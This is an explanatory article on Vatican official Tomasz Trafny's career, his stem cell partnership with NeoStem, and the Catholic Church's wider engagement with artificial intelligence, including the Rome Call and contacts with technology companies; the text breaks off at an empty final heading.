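# Tomasz Trafny on the Catholic Church's engagement with artificial intelligence

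## Who is Tomasz Trafny, and what does the Vatican's culture office do?

Tomasz Trafny is a Polish Catholic priest and Vatican official who in 2006 became head of the science and faith department of the Pontifical Council for Culture. The council was part of the Roman Curia, the Catholic Church's central administration, and dealt with artists, scholars and scientists. In 2022 Pope Francis merged it into a larger department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Most of Trafny's documented work concerns medicine and the life sciences, especially a partnership on adult stem cells. Artificial intelligence became part of that work later, mainly through the council's 2017 plenary assembly, a meeting of all its members that discussed AI alongside neuroscience.

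The Vatican has worked on the ethics of AI for a decade, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2025), which says this work has significantly influenced technology leaders, particularly at Microsoft and IBM. Two popes, several cardinals and at least seven Vatican bodies have taken part. Trafny is one of the officials involved, though not a senior one by the Curia's standards.

### Career

Trafny was born in 1970 in Darłowo, a town on Poland's Baltic coast. He studied philosophy and theology at the Catholic University of Lublin and became a priest of the Lublin archdiocese in 1996. According to Vatican Conference 2018's *Msgr. Tomasz Trafny* (2018), his early posts were in a parish at Kazimierz Dolny and as chaplain at a hospice and at the Medical University of Lublin. He continued with postgraduate studies in philosophy in Lublin and then at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. None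 of his published biographies mentions a degree in a natural science or in computing.

In 2006 Trafny took on the science and faith department and became executive director of STOQ (Science, Theology and the Ontological Quest), a programme run jointly by Rome's pontifical universities. He held the STOQ post until 2012. The most exact dates come from World Science Forum's *Msgr. Tomasz Trafny*, a speaker's biography for a 2017 meeting. A foundation grew out of the programme, and Trafny became secretary of its scientific committee in 2013 and general secretary of its board of trustees in 2014. From 2014 to 2016 he also sat on the advisory board of the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on science and religion, among other subjects, and had been STOQ's main named backer.

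By 2021 he had also taken on a diplomatic role as deputy commissioner general of the Holy See's pavilions at the world expositions in Beijing and Dubai. Vatican Conference 2021's *Monsignor Tomasz Trafny* lists more than 30 papers, three books co-written or edited, and more than 200 international conferences and meetings. It gives his interests as the philosophy of science and of religion, epistemology, the environment, and philosophical anthropology, which in Church usage means the account of what a human being is. It connects philosophical anthropology to biology, regenerative medicine and the neurocognitive sciences. AI was not among the interests listed in 2021.

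These biographies deserve some caution. All of them are speaker's pages for conferences, and organisers usually print what a speaker's office sends them. The 2018 version repeats Adult Stem Cell Conference's *Reverend Tomasz Trafny*, from 2011, almost word for word. It still lists him as executive director of STOQ, six years after the World Science Forum says he left that job. The biographies' agreement on the main facts is therefore worth little more than one source, though nobody has much reason to get those facts wrong.

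It is unclear what post Trafny holds in 2026. In 2021 he signed a newsletter essay, *Following the Path of Dialogue Between Science and Faith for Humanity*, as head of the science and faith department and general secretary of the STOQ Foundation. Searches in English, Italian and Polish found nothing later about his position. Catholic-Hierarchy's directory entry, *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, does not list him among the dicastery's leaders, but this proves very little because the entry stops at the rank of under-secretary, and a department head would normally rank lower. GCatholic's *Recent Appointments in the Roman Curia*, which covers December 2025 to late November 2026, does not list him either. He may still be in the job, or he may have left it at any time in the past five years. It is also unclear whether the merged dicastery kept a department under the old name.

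### The culture office and the doctrine office

John Paul II founded the Pontifical Council for Culture in 1982. For most of Trafny's documented career, the Curia worked under *Pastor Bonus*, the constitution John Paul II issued in 1988. Under it, the council's task was to foster relations between the Holy See and the world of human culture, including people who work in the sciences. The council held meetings, sponsored courses and talked with people who often did not share the Church's beliefs.

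On paper, the merger changed little about this. Francis joined the council to the Congregation for Catholic Education, and the new dicastery was created on 5 June 2022. It has two sections. The Section for Education sets principles for Catholic schools and universities and hears certain appeals, so it has administrative power over institutions. The Section for Culture inherited the council's work and, according to the Vatican's official profile, *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, "promotes and supports relations between the Holy See and the world of culture." The profile places the whole dicastery's work within "Christian anthropology", a particular account of what people are. In the Vatican's *Address of the Holy Father to the Participants of the Plenary Assembly* (2024), Francis called combining the two spheres a risk and reaffirmed the importance of doing so.

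The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, by contrast, promotes and protects Catholic teaching on faith and morals, examines writings and opinions that seem to conflict with it, and answers questions about what it is. *Pastor Bonus* required other departments to submit documents touching on faith or morals to the doctrine office before publication. Although the culture office could start a discussion about embryo research or brain implants, it could not decide by itself what Catholics must believe about them.

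Trafny's statements are poor evidence of Catholic doctrine. In Catholic law the authority to teach belongs to the pope and the bishops, and Trafny is a priest ("monsignor" is an honorary title that gives him no share in that authority). If he tells a conference that the Church has nothing to fear from some technology, the remark doesn't bind Catholics, and the next official may put it differently. His statements are useful evidence of how one office has worked and which questions its staff thought worth raising with scientists, especially since he ran the department for at least fifteen years.

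The culture office can take part in weightier Church teaching, as it did with *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document* reported that the office's prefect, Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed the note with Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the doctrine office, and that Pope Francis approved it. An encyclical, a teaching letter from the pope to the whole Church, such as Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* of May 2026, ranks above such a note.

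### STOQ

STOQ was the closest thing the culture office had to a standing programme on science, and it was already running when Trafny inherited it. Cardinal Paul Poupard, then president of the council, presented its second phase at the Vatican in March 2005, the year before Trafny arrived.

Three universities in Rome, the Lateran, the Gregorian and the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum, formed the project's core. Other pontifical universities took part to varying degrees, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican unveils project bringing together Science and Theology*. The Council for Culture coordinated the project, and the John Templeton Foundation and other sponsors in Italy and abroad funded it. The Vatican's bulletin (2005) describes Templeton's support as ample and says that it paid for inviting teachers.

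Poupard called teaching the "first and fundamental level" of the programme. Each university offered its own graduate courses in the dialogue between science and faith, leading to a master's degree or a licentiate (the Roman degree between the bachelor's and the doctorate), and students could transfer credits between universities. Joint programmes with public and private universities outside the system were meant to give some students a doubly recognised degree. The programme also offered scholarships for doctoral theses and held an international congress in November 2005 on infinity in science, philosophy and theology. The choice of subject suggests a preference for topics that mathematicians, philosophers and theologians can all discuss and that don't affect anyone's funding or medical treatment. Trafny directed STOQ's publishing arm, the STOQ Project Research Series.

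Poupard said the aim was dialogue between fields of study that "in the modern age, have slowly become separated." He wanted "firm bridges" between science, philosophy and theology, built by having practitioners of each talk to one another. This assumes that the separation was a loss, which one could dispute. Many scientists would answer that physics did rather well once physicists stopped consulting theologians. But Poupard's plan did not really require them to think otherwise. It trained people, mostly within Church universities, to know enough science to discuss it with scientists, and that seems worthwhile for the Church whether or not physicists feel any need of it.

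The later STOQ Foundation stayed close to the culture office. Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, Poupard's successor, appointed its president, Renato Poletti, a career administrator with a degree in forestry and environmental sciences, according to Vatican Conference 2021's *Renato Poletti*. Trafny was the foundation's general secretary while he ran the Vatican department for science, so an outsider dealing with one was in practice dealing with the other. Trafny also spent years on the advisory board of Templeton, one of the chief patrons of the Vatican's science dialogue, though the biographies do not suggest anything improper in this.

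### Who handles AI at the Vatican

Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop, speaks about AI more often than anyone else in the culture office. He is secretary of the Section for Culture, second there to the prefect, and became a titular archbishop, one without a diocese, on 21 November 2026. AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers and technologists together, invited him to discuss the Vatican's part in what it called the AI revolution, along with *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book by the dicastery's AI Research Group. In spring 2026 Tighe took part in a Vatican seminar on governing AI, where he spoke of the Church's "moral authority" and recalled that Leo XIV had made AI a priority of his pontificate, as Giribaldi and Rogacin reported in *Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican* (2026). Tighe outranks Trafny, so it matters which of them made a statement on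 AI attributed to "the Vatican's culture office".

Other Vatican bodies have at least as strong a claim to the subject of AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which works on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, a set of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed at the outset. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists whom the pope appoints, made AI a major topic of its 2024 gathering. The Sweden-based AI researcher Virginia Dignum was a guest, and Olsson (2024), in *Virginia Dignum invited to the Vatican to lecture on AI*, described a discussion of how AI might help with some of the world's biggest problems. EWTN's *Dicastery for Culture and Education* lists neither academy among those the culture office coordinates, which cover theology, archaeology, Latin and similar subjects.

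Leo XIV approved the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence ("interdicasterial" means across departments) to connect the many Vatican offices working on AI. The decision is dated 12 May 2026, and the Vatican published it four days later. *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists the commission's seven members. They are that dicastery, which handles social questions such as migration and poverty; the dicasteries for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication; and the academies for life, of sciences and of social sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City, send observers.

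The commission's powers are modest, and its mandate does not let it issue doctrine or overrule a member. The coordinating dicastery is to help the members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. The members also keep in touch with experts and support local churches. Judging by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the members mostly used the first meeting, on 17 June 2026, to tell one another what they were already doing. Possible first steps included mapping existing initiatives and writing guidelines for the Vatican's own use of AI. The need for such a map suggests that the Vatican's offices had worked together only loosely until then.

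The human development dicastery coordinates the commission for the first year. Cardinal Michael Czerny led the commission as the dicastery's prefect, and when Sister Alessandra Smerilli succeeded him as prefect in September, she left him in charge of coordinating it. GCatholic lists Smerilli as the commission's president, but her dicastery's page is the better authority on who coordinates it.

The account of the June meeting does not name the culture office's representative, and no known source connects Trafny with the commission or with the drafting of *Antiqua et nova*. His documented years in office, 2006 to 2021, ended before either existed. During those years, his department was responsible for finding scientists and companies willing to talk with the Church, and its largest such effort concerned stem cells.

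## How did Trafny work with scientists and companies on stem cells?

In May 2010 the Pontifical Council for Culture announced an agreement with NeoStem, a small New York company developing treatments from adult stem cells. Trafny handled the deal for the Vatican. Over the next three years the partners held two conferences there and published a book, which makes the partnership the best-documented example of how he works.

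Adult stem cells, which doctors usually take from the patient's own body, normally turn into only a few types of cell, and doctors have used them in bone marrow transplants for decades. Embryonic stem cells can become any kind of human cell, but taking them destroys an early embryo created through in-vitro fertilisation. The Church objects to this. Pope Benedict XVI told participants in the first conference that every human being has a right to life from conception, so no benefit to one person can justify destroying another, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Udienza ai partecipanti al convegno internazionale sulle cellule staminali adulte* (2011). He generally saw no such problem with cells from adults, from umbilical cord blood or from fetuses that had died naturally. Many scientists reply that the embryos used would never have become babies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican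 signs deal to collaborate on adult stem cell research*.

### The agreement and the money

The partners met more or less by chance. Trafny told Gallagher in *Vatican and biopharma company collaborate* that their New York offices were in the same building and that some people introduced them. Wright reports in *NeoStem's CEO Spearheads Stem Cell Research Collaboration With The Roman Catholic Church* that about five months passed between the first meeting and the signing. NeoStem's chief executive, Robin Smith, who is Jewish, sent the Church's representatives home with 80 articles on stem cells and bought herself a copy of *Catholicism for Dummies*.

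NeoStem worked through its charity, the Stem for Life Foundation, and the council through its own, STOQ International. The two charities planned courses for theology and philosophy faculties and a conference at the Vatican, and they hoped to sponsor research. The organisers called the agreement the Vatican's first contract with an outside commercial venture to advance stem cell research. Trafny told Gallagher that the agreement was confidential, so outsiders know only what the two partners chose to say about its terms.

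Reports agree on a figure of $1 million but not on what it was for. *The Initiative*, the Adult Stem Cell Conference organisers' account, says STOQ International committed the money to start the collaboration. Winfield (2011), in *Vatican, biotech firm host adult stem cell meeting*, described a five-year initiative to promote adult stem cell therapies and research. The Progress Educational Trust reported a donation to the Stem for Life Foundation, while Dimond wrote that the Vatican had supported research on one particular NeoStem technology. John Wagner, a transplant doctor at the University of Minnesota who spoke at the 2011 conference, recalled in *The First International Vatican Adult Stem Cell Conference* that Church representatives there said the money was mainly for public education. Wagner's version seems the most likely, since it fits the partners' decision to work through charities.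 None of these reports shows how much the Vatican actually paid.

### Trafny's reasons

At a Vatican press conference on 16 June 2011, Trafny began with the questions he expected journalists to ask: why a culture office was involved in cell research, why it was working with a company, and what the two had planned. His Italian text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione del convegno sulle cellule staminali adulte* (2011).

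Trafny said the council's job was to talk with every expression of contemporary culture, and that science shapes that culture deeply. He called the council's interest in stem cells "rather limited" and said it wanted to explore how the research would affect culture in the medium and long term. He expected regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or regrow damaged tissue, to change how people see both medicine and the human being. He called medicine the most humanistic of the natural sciences, an idea he borrowed from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino. He noted that people meet a doctor before they are born and that longer lives raise questions about care and pensions.

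This answer is sensible but very broad, because by the same reasoning a culture office could take up almost any technology that changes how people live. Trafny seems to have accepted that. In *Vatican, N.Y. Firm Connect on Bioethics*, he told the National Catholic Register that the council's duty was to help the pope understand where society was heading and, if possible, to predict it.

Trafny gave two reasons for choosing NeoStem. The company shared the Church's concern to protect human life at every stage, and it wanted to study the cultural effects of its work. He said it was far from obvious that a biopharmaceutical company would do both. The collaboration was open to other institutions "sharing the same values", so a partner had to accept the Church's limit on embryo research before work began.

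It is hard to tell how far NeoStem shared the Church's values and how far its business happened to suit them. Smith said at the same press conference that human life needs protection at every stage. But according to the National Catholic Register, the company avoided embryonic cells primarily for safety reasons. Trafny made a similar argument when the paper raised the possibility that NeoStem might one day use them. Adult cells were the safest and most promising, he said, "so why should they spend money on something that is not promising". His argument relied on a forecast about the science, which a good result with embryonic cells could have undermined.

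On 8 November, the day before the conference opened, Trafny set out two tasks for it in a statement printed in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione del convegno internazionale "Adult Stem Cells"* (2011). The first was to look at stem cells from outside the usual bioethical debate and ask some provocative questions, such as whether doctors' Hippocratic oath should extend to all the life sciences, now that laboratory scientists can also intervene at every stage of human life. The second was to explain sophisticated medical results to non-experts. He had said in June that the intended audience was bishops, ambassadors, health ministers and journalists.

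The conference spent rather little time on cultural questions. Adult Stem Cell Conference's *Conference Schedule* gives most of the first two days to medicine and the last morning to four talks on philosophy and education, including one on the Hippocratic oath and another on whether the life sciences would change "our vision of man". This seems a strange way to divide three days if the council was mainly interested in how stem cells would affect culture. It makes more sense for a conference meant to teach churchmen and officials that adult stem cells work.

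### The invitation to supporters of embryonic research

Trafny also said in June that supporters of embryonic research would speak at the conference and be able to "explain the reasoning behind their position" (Glatz, 2011, *Vatican, biotech firm host congress to promote adult stem-cell therapy*). His written statement does not include this promise, so he probably made it while answering questions.

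At least one such supporter, the University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Arthur Caplan, did speak. He had welcomed President Obama's decision to fund embryonic research in a 2009 column, which Johnson reproduced in *Caplan Weighs In On Obama Stem Cell Policy*. Caplan moderated the conference's bioethics panel, but neither panelist was likely to argue for embryonic research. David Prentice of the Family Research Council, an American conservative group, regarded it as unethical. Peter Hollands of the University of Westminster thought all scientists in the field should be working on adult cells instead, according to the National Catholic Register's *Adult Stem-Cell Therapies Are the Future, Scientist Says*.

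No session in the schedule appears to cover the case for embryonic research. According to Hamel (2011), in *Vatican conference raises awareness of adult stem cell advances*, Caplan used his time to warn against hype, false hope and the advertising of dubious treatments to patients. Wagner noticed a "relative silence" about embryonic cells. Somebody may have made the case during a discussion, but Trafny does not seem to have kept his promise in any substantial way. No explanation from him is on record.

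Wagner was still fairly impressed. He suspected that he disagreed with some presenters, and he wanted more detail on how the Church planned to build bridges with scientists. But he was surprised that it wished to do so, and he thought the wish was "seemingly sincere".

Such invitations could be sensitive. The Pontifical Academy for Life had planned a congress on stem cells for 25–28 April 2012, with George Daley, a leading researcher on embryonic cells, as keynote speaker. Callaway reports in *Vatican Calls Off Stem-Cell Conference* that the academy asked speakers to discuss only adult cells, though Daley planned to mention embryonic ones for historical context. The academy cancelled the event on 23 March.

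Its officials blamed a lack of money, and Father Scott Borgman of the academy said they were thousands of euros short (Glatz 2012, *Organizers*). The head of a Catholic medical federation helping to organise the congress added that the Vatican was holding too many stem cell conferences too close together. Trafny's conference had taken place five months earlier, with a company as sponsor and many of the same speakers.

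But some of the academy's own members had objected to the speakers, and this probably played a part. The academy's chancellor, Father Renzo Pegoraro, wrote to some members that "threats" from certain people were one reason for the cancellation, though not the decisive one. In a letter to the speakers the same day, he blamed a lack of sponsors and denied any decisive link with lobbying by pro-life activists. Catholic News Agency (2012), which reported both letters, called the explanations contrasting, though in both Pegoraro mentioned the money and denied that pressure had been decisive. The agency also quoted an unnamed member who said that a "higher authority" had ordered the academy to replace the unsuitable speakers, and that the academy had cancelled instead. The shortage of money is well attested and Pegoraro himself acknowledged the pressure, but the only source for the order is this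 unnamed member, who opposed the congress.

The academy also faced criticism from the other side. Christine Mummery, a stem cell scientist in the Netherlands, declined her invitation because she expected that people who worked with embryonic cells would "be the bad guys". If Trafny had scheduled a real defence of embryonic research, he would probably have faced similar objections from Catholics, and some scientists might still have refused to come.

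### *The Healing Cell* and the second conference

*The Healing Cell* came out on 2 April 2013. Its authors were Smith, Trafny and Max Gomez, a medical broadcaster and trustee of the Stem for Life Foundation. Cardinal Ravasi wrote the foreword, and the book included an address by Benedict, who had received the first copy in June 2012. Trafny hoped it would help people see that they need not choose between faith and science. According to Vatican Radio, the book covered emerging treatments that could "cure diabetes" and stop diseases such as Alzheimer's. These were large claims at a time when the established uses of adult stem cells were mostly in diseases of the blood.

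The second conference took place on 11–13 April. Vatican Information Service's *Church Supports High Quality Ethical Investigation* (2013) quotes Trafny at length on how the project's aims had changed. He said the organisers first studied the research to understand it, then realised that modern science was so difficult for outsiders that somebody had to explain it to them. Now they wanted "to have a cultural influence on society" by drawing attention to excellent research that also protected human life from conception.

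By 2013, Trafny was openly trying to persuade people. The organisers went further, writing in Adult Stem Cell Conference's *The Conference* that the event was meant to end the dispute over embryonic research. It is proper for a Church to campaign for its moral views, but a conference with that aim is a poor place to find out whether the other side has good arguments.

The event attracted serious scientists, including John Gurdon, who had shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine and gave the keynote on the second day. He told Vatican Radio that there was "a lot to be said for using adult stem cells" because the narrower range of cells they form might be useful (*Nobel Prize winner speaks at Vatican Adult Stem Cell conference*, 2013).

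*Smoke and mirrors*, an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, called the conference "a shamelessly choreographed performance" in which sick children shared the stage with companies that wanted to speed their therapies to patients. It said that the programme left no room for questions, and that the Vatican liked adult stem cells simply because they involved no embryos, while ignoring the ethics of false hope. Some of this seems overheated. The editorial also attacked a vote in the Italian parliament to loosen the rules on stem cell treatments, for which the conference was not responsible, and it acknowledged that the Stem for Life Foundation said it favoured strict regulation.

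Their central complaint is harder to dismiss because Caplan, who spoke at the first conference, made much the same one afterwards. In a column that Yee quotes in *Vatican stem cell conference*, he wrote that some of the science was excellent but that too much time went to claims of cure based on patients' testimonials and small studies. According to the editorial, the main organiser of the 2013 Vatican conference on stem cell treatments was the Stem for Life Foundation, a charity launched by a stem cell company.

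### What NeoStem gained

Smith spoke openly about the partnership's commercial value. "This is the Vatican seal of approval," she told the Los Angeles Times, comparing it to the Good Housekeeping seal, an American mark of approval for household products. NeoStem, which was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, had not yet made a profit, and its shares had fallen about 70% from their high of the past year. Smith stressed that the Vatican owned no NeoStem shares. Alan Trounson, who ran California's public stem cell institute, asked who would buy into a company with a falling share price.

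Trafny answered that the Vatican had chosen the company for its ethics. "We struggled to find the right partner," he said at the November press conference, according to Angelus News, adding that NeoStem, although a business, had "a very clear ethical statement" against destroying embryos. That explains why he preferred NeoStem to other companies, but it doesn't answer the objection that even an ethical company can use the Vatican's name to attract investors. Asked during Trafny's interview with Gallagher whether NeoStem qualified as a socially responsible investment for Catholics, Smith said that it would suit an investor who valued human life, and Trafny agreed: "It's true because we share the same values". A Vatican official probably shouldn't say that about a business partner's shares. The venture could help the Church's reputation too, since Trafny said it showed that the Church was "not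 against science".

Trafny also supported a scientific claim that other researchers soon disputed. NeoStem held the exclusive licence to what it called very small embryonic-like stem cells, or VSELs, which were supposed to come from adults yet develop into many kinds of tissue, much as embryonic cells do. In 2010 Trafny said that the council was "particularly excited" about them and that the partnership could lead to significant funding for VSEL research. Their discoverer, Mariusz Ratajczak, spoke at the first conference. But four successive studies failed to find cells with the properties he had described, BioEdge reported, and the leader of the latest, Irving Weissman of Stanford, believed that the supposed cells were debris from dying ones. The Progress Educational Trust thought that the debate was not over. The US National Institutes of Health had also supported the research, awarding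 NeoStem about $1.2 million for work on the same cells. The Church had a particular reason to want VSELs to exist, because they promised the powers of embryonic cells without the use of embryos, but checking a partner's ethics did not protect it against weak science.

This history is only a limited guide to how Trafny might deal with AI companies. The Church had one clear prohibition concerning stem cells, and a rival technology already avoided it, so he could look for a company that used that technology. There is no obvious equivalent among AI developers. NeoStem was small and short of money, and had much more to gain from the Vatican's approval than Microsoft or Google would. Above all, Trafny never had to ask NeoStem to give up something it wanted to do.

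## What does Trafny say about AI, and why dialogue rather than condemnation?

Trafny's only known statement on AI is one sentence from 2021 in the newsletter of the Cura Foundation, a health charity whose president, Robin Smith, was his partner in the stem cell work. He wrote that CRISPR gene editing, "artificial intelligence and other means of human enhancement" might lead people to "hard decisions about how we change our bodies and minds". CRISPR alters DNA at chosen points, and human enhancement means using drugs, genetics or devices to raise human abilities above the normal level. Trafny did not say what the decisions would be or who should make them.

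Trafny was describing AI as something people might do to themselves, like editing their genes. That fits a brain implant, but not much of what most people now mean by AI. A program that sorts job applications doesn't change anyone's body. One sentence in a charity's newsletter is weak evidence of how he sees AI, though grouping it with gene editing does match the rest of his work, which is mostly about medicine and biology. Elsewhere in the essay he worried about misinformation and polarisation online, but he was writing about the pandemic and did not connect either problem with AI.

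Trafny had an earlier connection to the subject. In April 2018 the culture office held *Unite to Cure*, the fourth in its series of medical conferences at the Vatican. The programme, Pontifical Council for Culture's *Unite to Cure* (2018), lists the STOQ Foundation, where Trafny was general secretary, among the event's creators. *'Unite to Cure' event in the Vatican focuses on impact of technology* (Bordoni, 2018) reports that participants discussed AI, virtual reality and big data in health care, and how technology might bring care to poorer countries. But the article quotes a specialist in children's rare diseases, not Trafny, and in an interview about the conference, Trafny talked about gene editing.

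Few of the conferences Trafny attended have transcripts, so he has probably said more about AI than is now available to read. Spanish-language coverage and recent news may also contain remarks that have not been found.

### His case for dialogue

Trafny's reasons for preferring dialogue therefore come almost entirely from his comments on other sciences. He explained them most fully in the 2018 interview *Health and scientific research* with SIR, an Italian Catholic news agency. When the interviewer said that many people think the Church is obscurantist and opposed to scientific progress, Trafny agreed that the prejudice lingered. But he thought scientists were increasingly aware that a purely technical approach was too narrow and that they also needed to consider ethical, cultural and anthropological questions.

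He then applied this to CRISPR, which he called probably one of the most controversial technologies and potentially risky. But he said his office concentrated on its benefits, since it could treat countless genetic disorders. The office intended to "accompany" the people developing such technologies "without erecting new barriers".

His main reason was that people had to ask how far they could go "now, while this technique is still being developed and refined", not after everything was settled. The British scholar David Collingridge described this familiar problem in technology policy in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, the technology is hard to change. Trafny's answer was to get involved early despite the uncertainty. His reasoning also suggests an argument against early condemnation, although he did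 not make it himself. A Church that condemns a technology at the start does so when it knows least about it, and gives developers little reason to keep it informed afterwards.

Trafny also pointed out that CRISPR was easier and cheaper than older methods and would spread to research centres everywhere. He drew no conclusion from this about condemnation, but it suggests that as more people can use a technique, a smaller share of them will stop because the Church objects. That seems at least as true of AI as of gene editing.

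Judging by the interview, Trafny thought the Church could offer developers questions that technical training does not raise, and a place to discuss them with people they would not otherwise meet. He was especially encouraged that the work with the Cura Foundation had brought different communities together fairly quickly. Giribaldi and Rogacin report that Tighe made a similar claim about AI in particular, crediting the Church with an ability to gather people. This is plausible, as few institutions could get a chief executive, a health minister and a bishop to accept the same invitation. The offer of questions is less obviously attractive, because universities and companies already employ ethicists, and a developer might wonder what a priest would add. Trafny would presumably answer that a priest adds anthropology, in the Church's sense of the word.

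Trafny seems to have thought that the Church also had something to learn here. In the 2021 essay, he proposed starting with a better understanding of human biology, including ageing, sickness and regeneration, and then adding the cultural side of life, such as cuisine, music and religion. Combining the two would help to "better define what it means to be human". That is a rather open position for an official of a Church that has taught about human nature for two thousand years. On this view, scientists help to define what is human, rather than only supplying facts to which theologians apply a finished doctrine.

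His description of the soul as an embodiment of "human reason, choice, empathy and uniqueness" is less helpful. It causes no problems in a discussion of gene editing, but it is awkward for AI, because chatbots already imitate reasoning well and empathy passably. Anyone who identifies humanity with those abilities has to explain why the imitations are not real reasoning and empathy. Catholic theologians have answers to this, but Trafny gave none in the essay.

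The dangers Trafny named in 2018 were all genetic. He feared upsetting the body's internal biological balance and creating "a new type of human being" with designed genes and perhaps enhanced traits. In 2021 he added AI to his list of technologies and "minds" to what people might change, but he named no new danger. He is not known to have discussed AI's effects on jobs, weapons, surveillance or the concentration of power.

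Trafny never explicitly argued against condemnation. He said the advice to build bridges came from Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, so it was his superiors' policy as well as his own preference. In his work on stem cells, dialogue did not replace condemnation. The Church had condemned the destruction of embryos long before he went looking for a company, and he chose one that already complied. The Church had no comparable prohibition on AI in 2021, which made dialogue the natural first step but also meant that a developer could come to Rome without giving anything up.

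Choosing dialogue never ruled out warnings. America traces the Vatican's interest back to 2007, when Benedict XVI told scientists at the Lateran University that contemporary life favoured "an artificial intelligence ever more enslaved to experimental techniques". He was probably complaining more about a narrow kind of human reasoning than about computers. He gave the warning in person, at a university that belonged to STOQ, which suggests that the Vatican saw no great conflict between criticising scientists and talking to them.

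Trafny wrote in 2021 that his office had once believed its mission was "simply to connect people and institutions", but had come to see that it must use those connections to draw up "a roadmap for our future". By that standard, the meetings between the Vatican and the AI companies are not enough unless they help produce such a roadmap.

### What talks with AI companies have produced

No known source shows Trafny organising any of the Vatican's main contacts with AI companies. The one most closely connected to him is the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting held by the culture office. Religion News Service (2024) describes it as a gathering of technology leaders and Catholic prelates at the monastery of Santa Maria sopra Minerva in Rome. Father Eric Salobir, a French Dominican, founded it. It has no website and follows the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear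 but may not reveal who said it.

The secrecy lets executives admit to worries about their own products without the press reporting it. It also makes the results almost impossible to assess, because outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings have changed anyone's mind or any product. The most visible result has been access to the pope. In March 2023 Francis spoke to a group of technology leaders, and the National Centre for Evangelisation's *What does the Church say about artificial intelligence?* includes the talk in its survey of Church statements on AI. Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher who writes about AI, told Religion News Service that several chief executives came regularly for private meetings with Francis. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, but what they discussed is not public.

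Salobir also runs Optic, a network on technology and ethics that works more openly. In 2018 it helped organise a hackathon at the Vatican, a short competition in which teams build software. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce supported it and the pope gave his blessing, according to Fortune (2019). Its subjects were interfaith dialogue, social inclusion, and migrants and refugees. These were worthy, but none required the sponsors to discuss their own conduct. Salobir convincingly told Fortune that such people come because founders who put all their time, money and energy into a company need the work to mean something, even if they are not religious.

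The best-known product of the Vatican's talks with companies is the Academy for Life's Rome Call for AI Ethics. The academy met in Rome in late February 2020 to discuss the "good" algorithm. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, presented the event with Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who specialises in the ethics of technology, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, a robotics engineer. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) contains all three speeches. Microsoft and IBM signed the Call at the end of the meeting. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

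Microsoft and IBM seem to have given up little by signing the Call. Microsoft had published six AI principles of its own in 2018, and they match the Call's almost item for item: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Call has no inspectors or penalties, so a company that broke it would suffer some embarrassment at most. *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, a study by a professor of canon law (Santoro, 2025), counts the Call among the Church's positive efforts to steer AI towards the common good. It may well have helped people inside Microsoft and IBM who already wanted their employers to take ethics seriously. But that would be a modest effect, and America's description of significant Vatican influence on the two companies seems overstated.

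The Vatican can be much stricter where it has the power to make rules, and some of its employees have firmer obligations than Microsoft has under the Rome Call. According to the National Centre for Evangelisation, the guidelines for Vatican City prohibit uses of AI that encourage crime or conflict with the pope's mission, and they require certain offices to label any text, music, photograph or video made with AI as "AI".

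One criticism of such codes has come from inside the Vatican. Shortly before Leo XIV's encyclical appeared in May 2026, the head of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, which works independently but under the culture office, predicted that the pope would show an ethical code to be insufficient. The complaint in USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* is less about enforcement than about failing to start with a person's inherent dignity, which the academy's head thought "irreconcilable with a digital android". Given his essay, Trafny would probably have agreed about where to start.

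### Anthropic and the Vatican

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has had some of the most visible recent contacts with the Church. Chris Olah, one of its co-founders, was among the speakers when the Vatican presented *Magnifica humanitas* on 25 May 2026. A commentator in Mind Matters (2026), who has written about faith and technology for years, was surprised by the invitation and took it as a sign of a significant shift.

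The invitation is a little surprising given what else the Vatican was doing that month. *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), from the Italian Catholic site SettimanaNews, interpreted the new arrangements for AI as a move away from an approach too closely identified with one milieu, one vocabulary and one network of advisers. On this reading, the Vatican would treat AI as a matter of work, peace, inequality and the dignity of the weakest, as well as of bioethics and dialogue with big technology companies. If so, it broadened its focus beyond the companies while giving one of them, Anthropic, a place on the platform. The two are compatible, but Anthropic's competitors could reasonably ask why they were not there.

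Anthropic has also invited a number of faith leaders to advise on an ethical framework for how Claude handles difficult moral questions, Mares reports in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics*. One was Father Brendan McGuire, a former technology executive who is now a parish priest in Los Altos, California. McGuire does not speak for the Vatican, and the company could ignore his advice. Even so, this looks more promising than a list of principles, because the advice concerns a particular product and goes to people who can change how it behaves.

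### Respectability and silence

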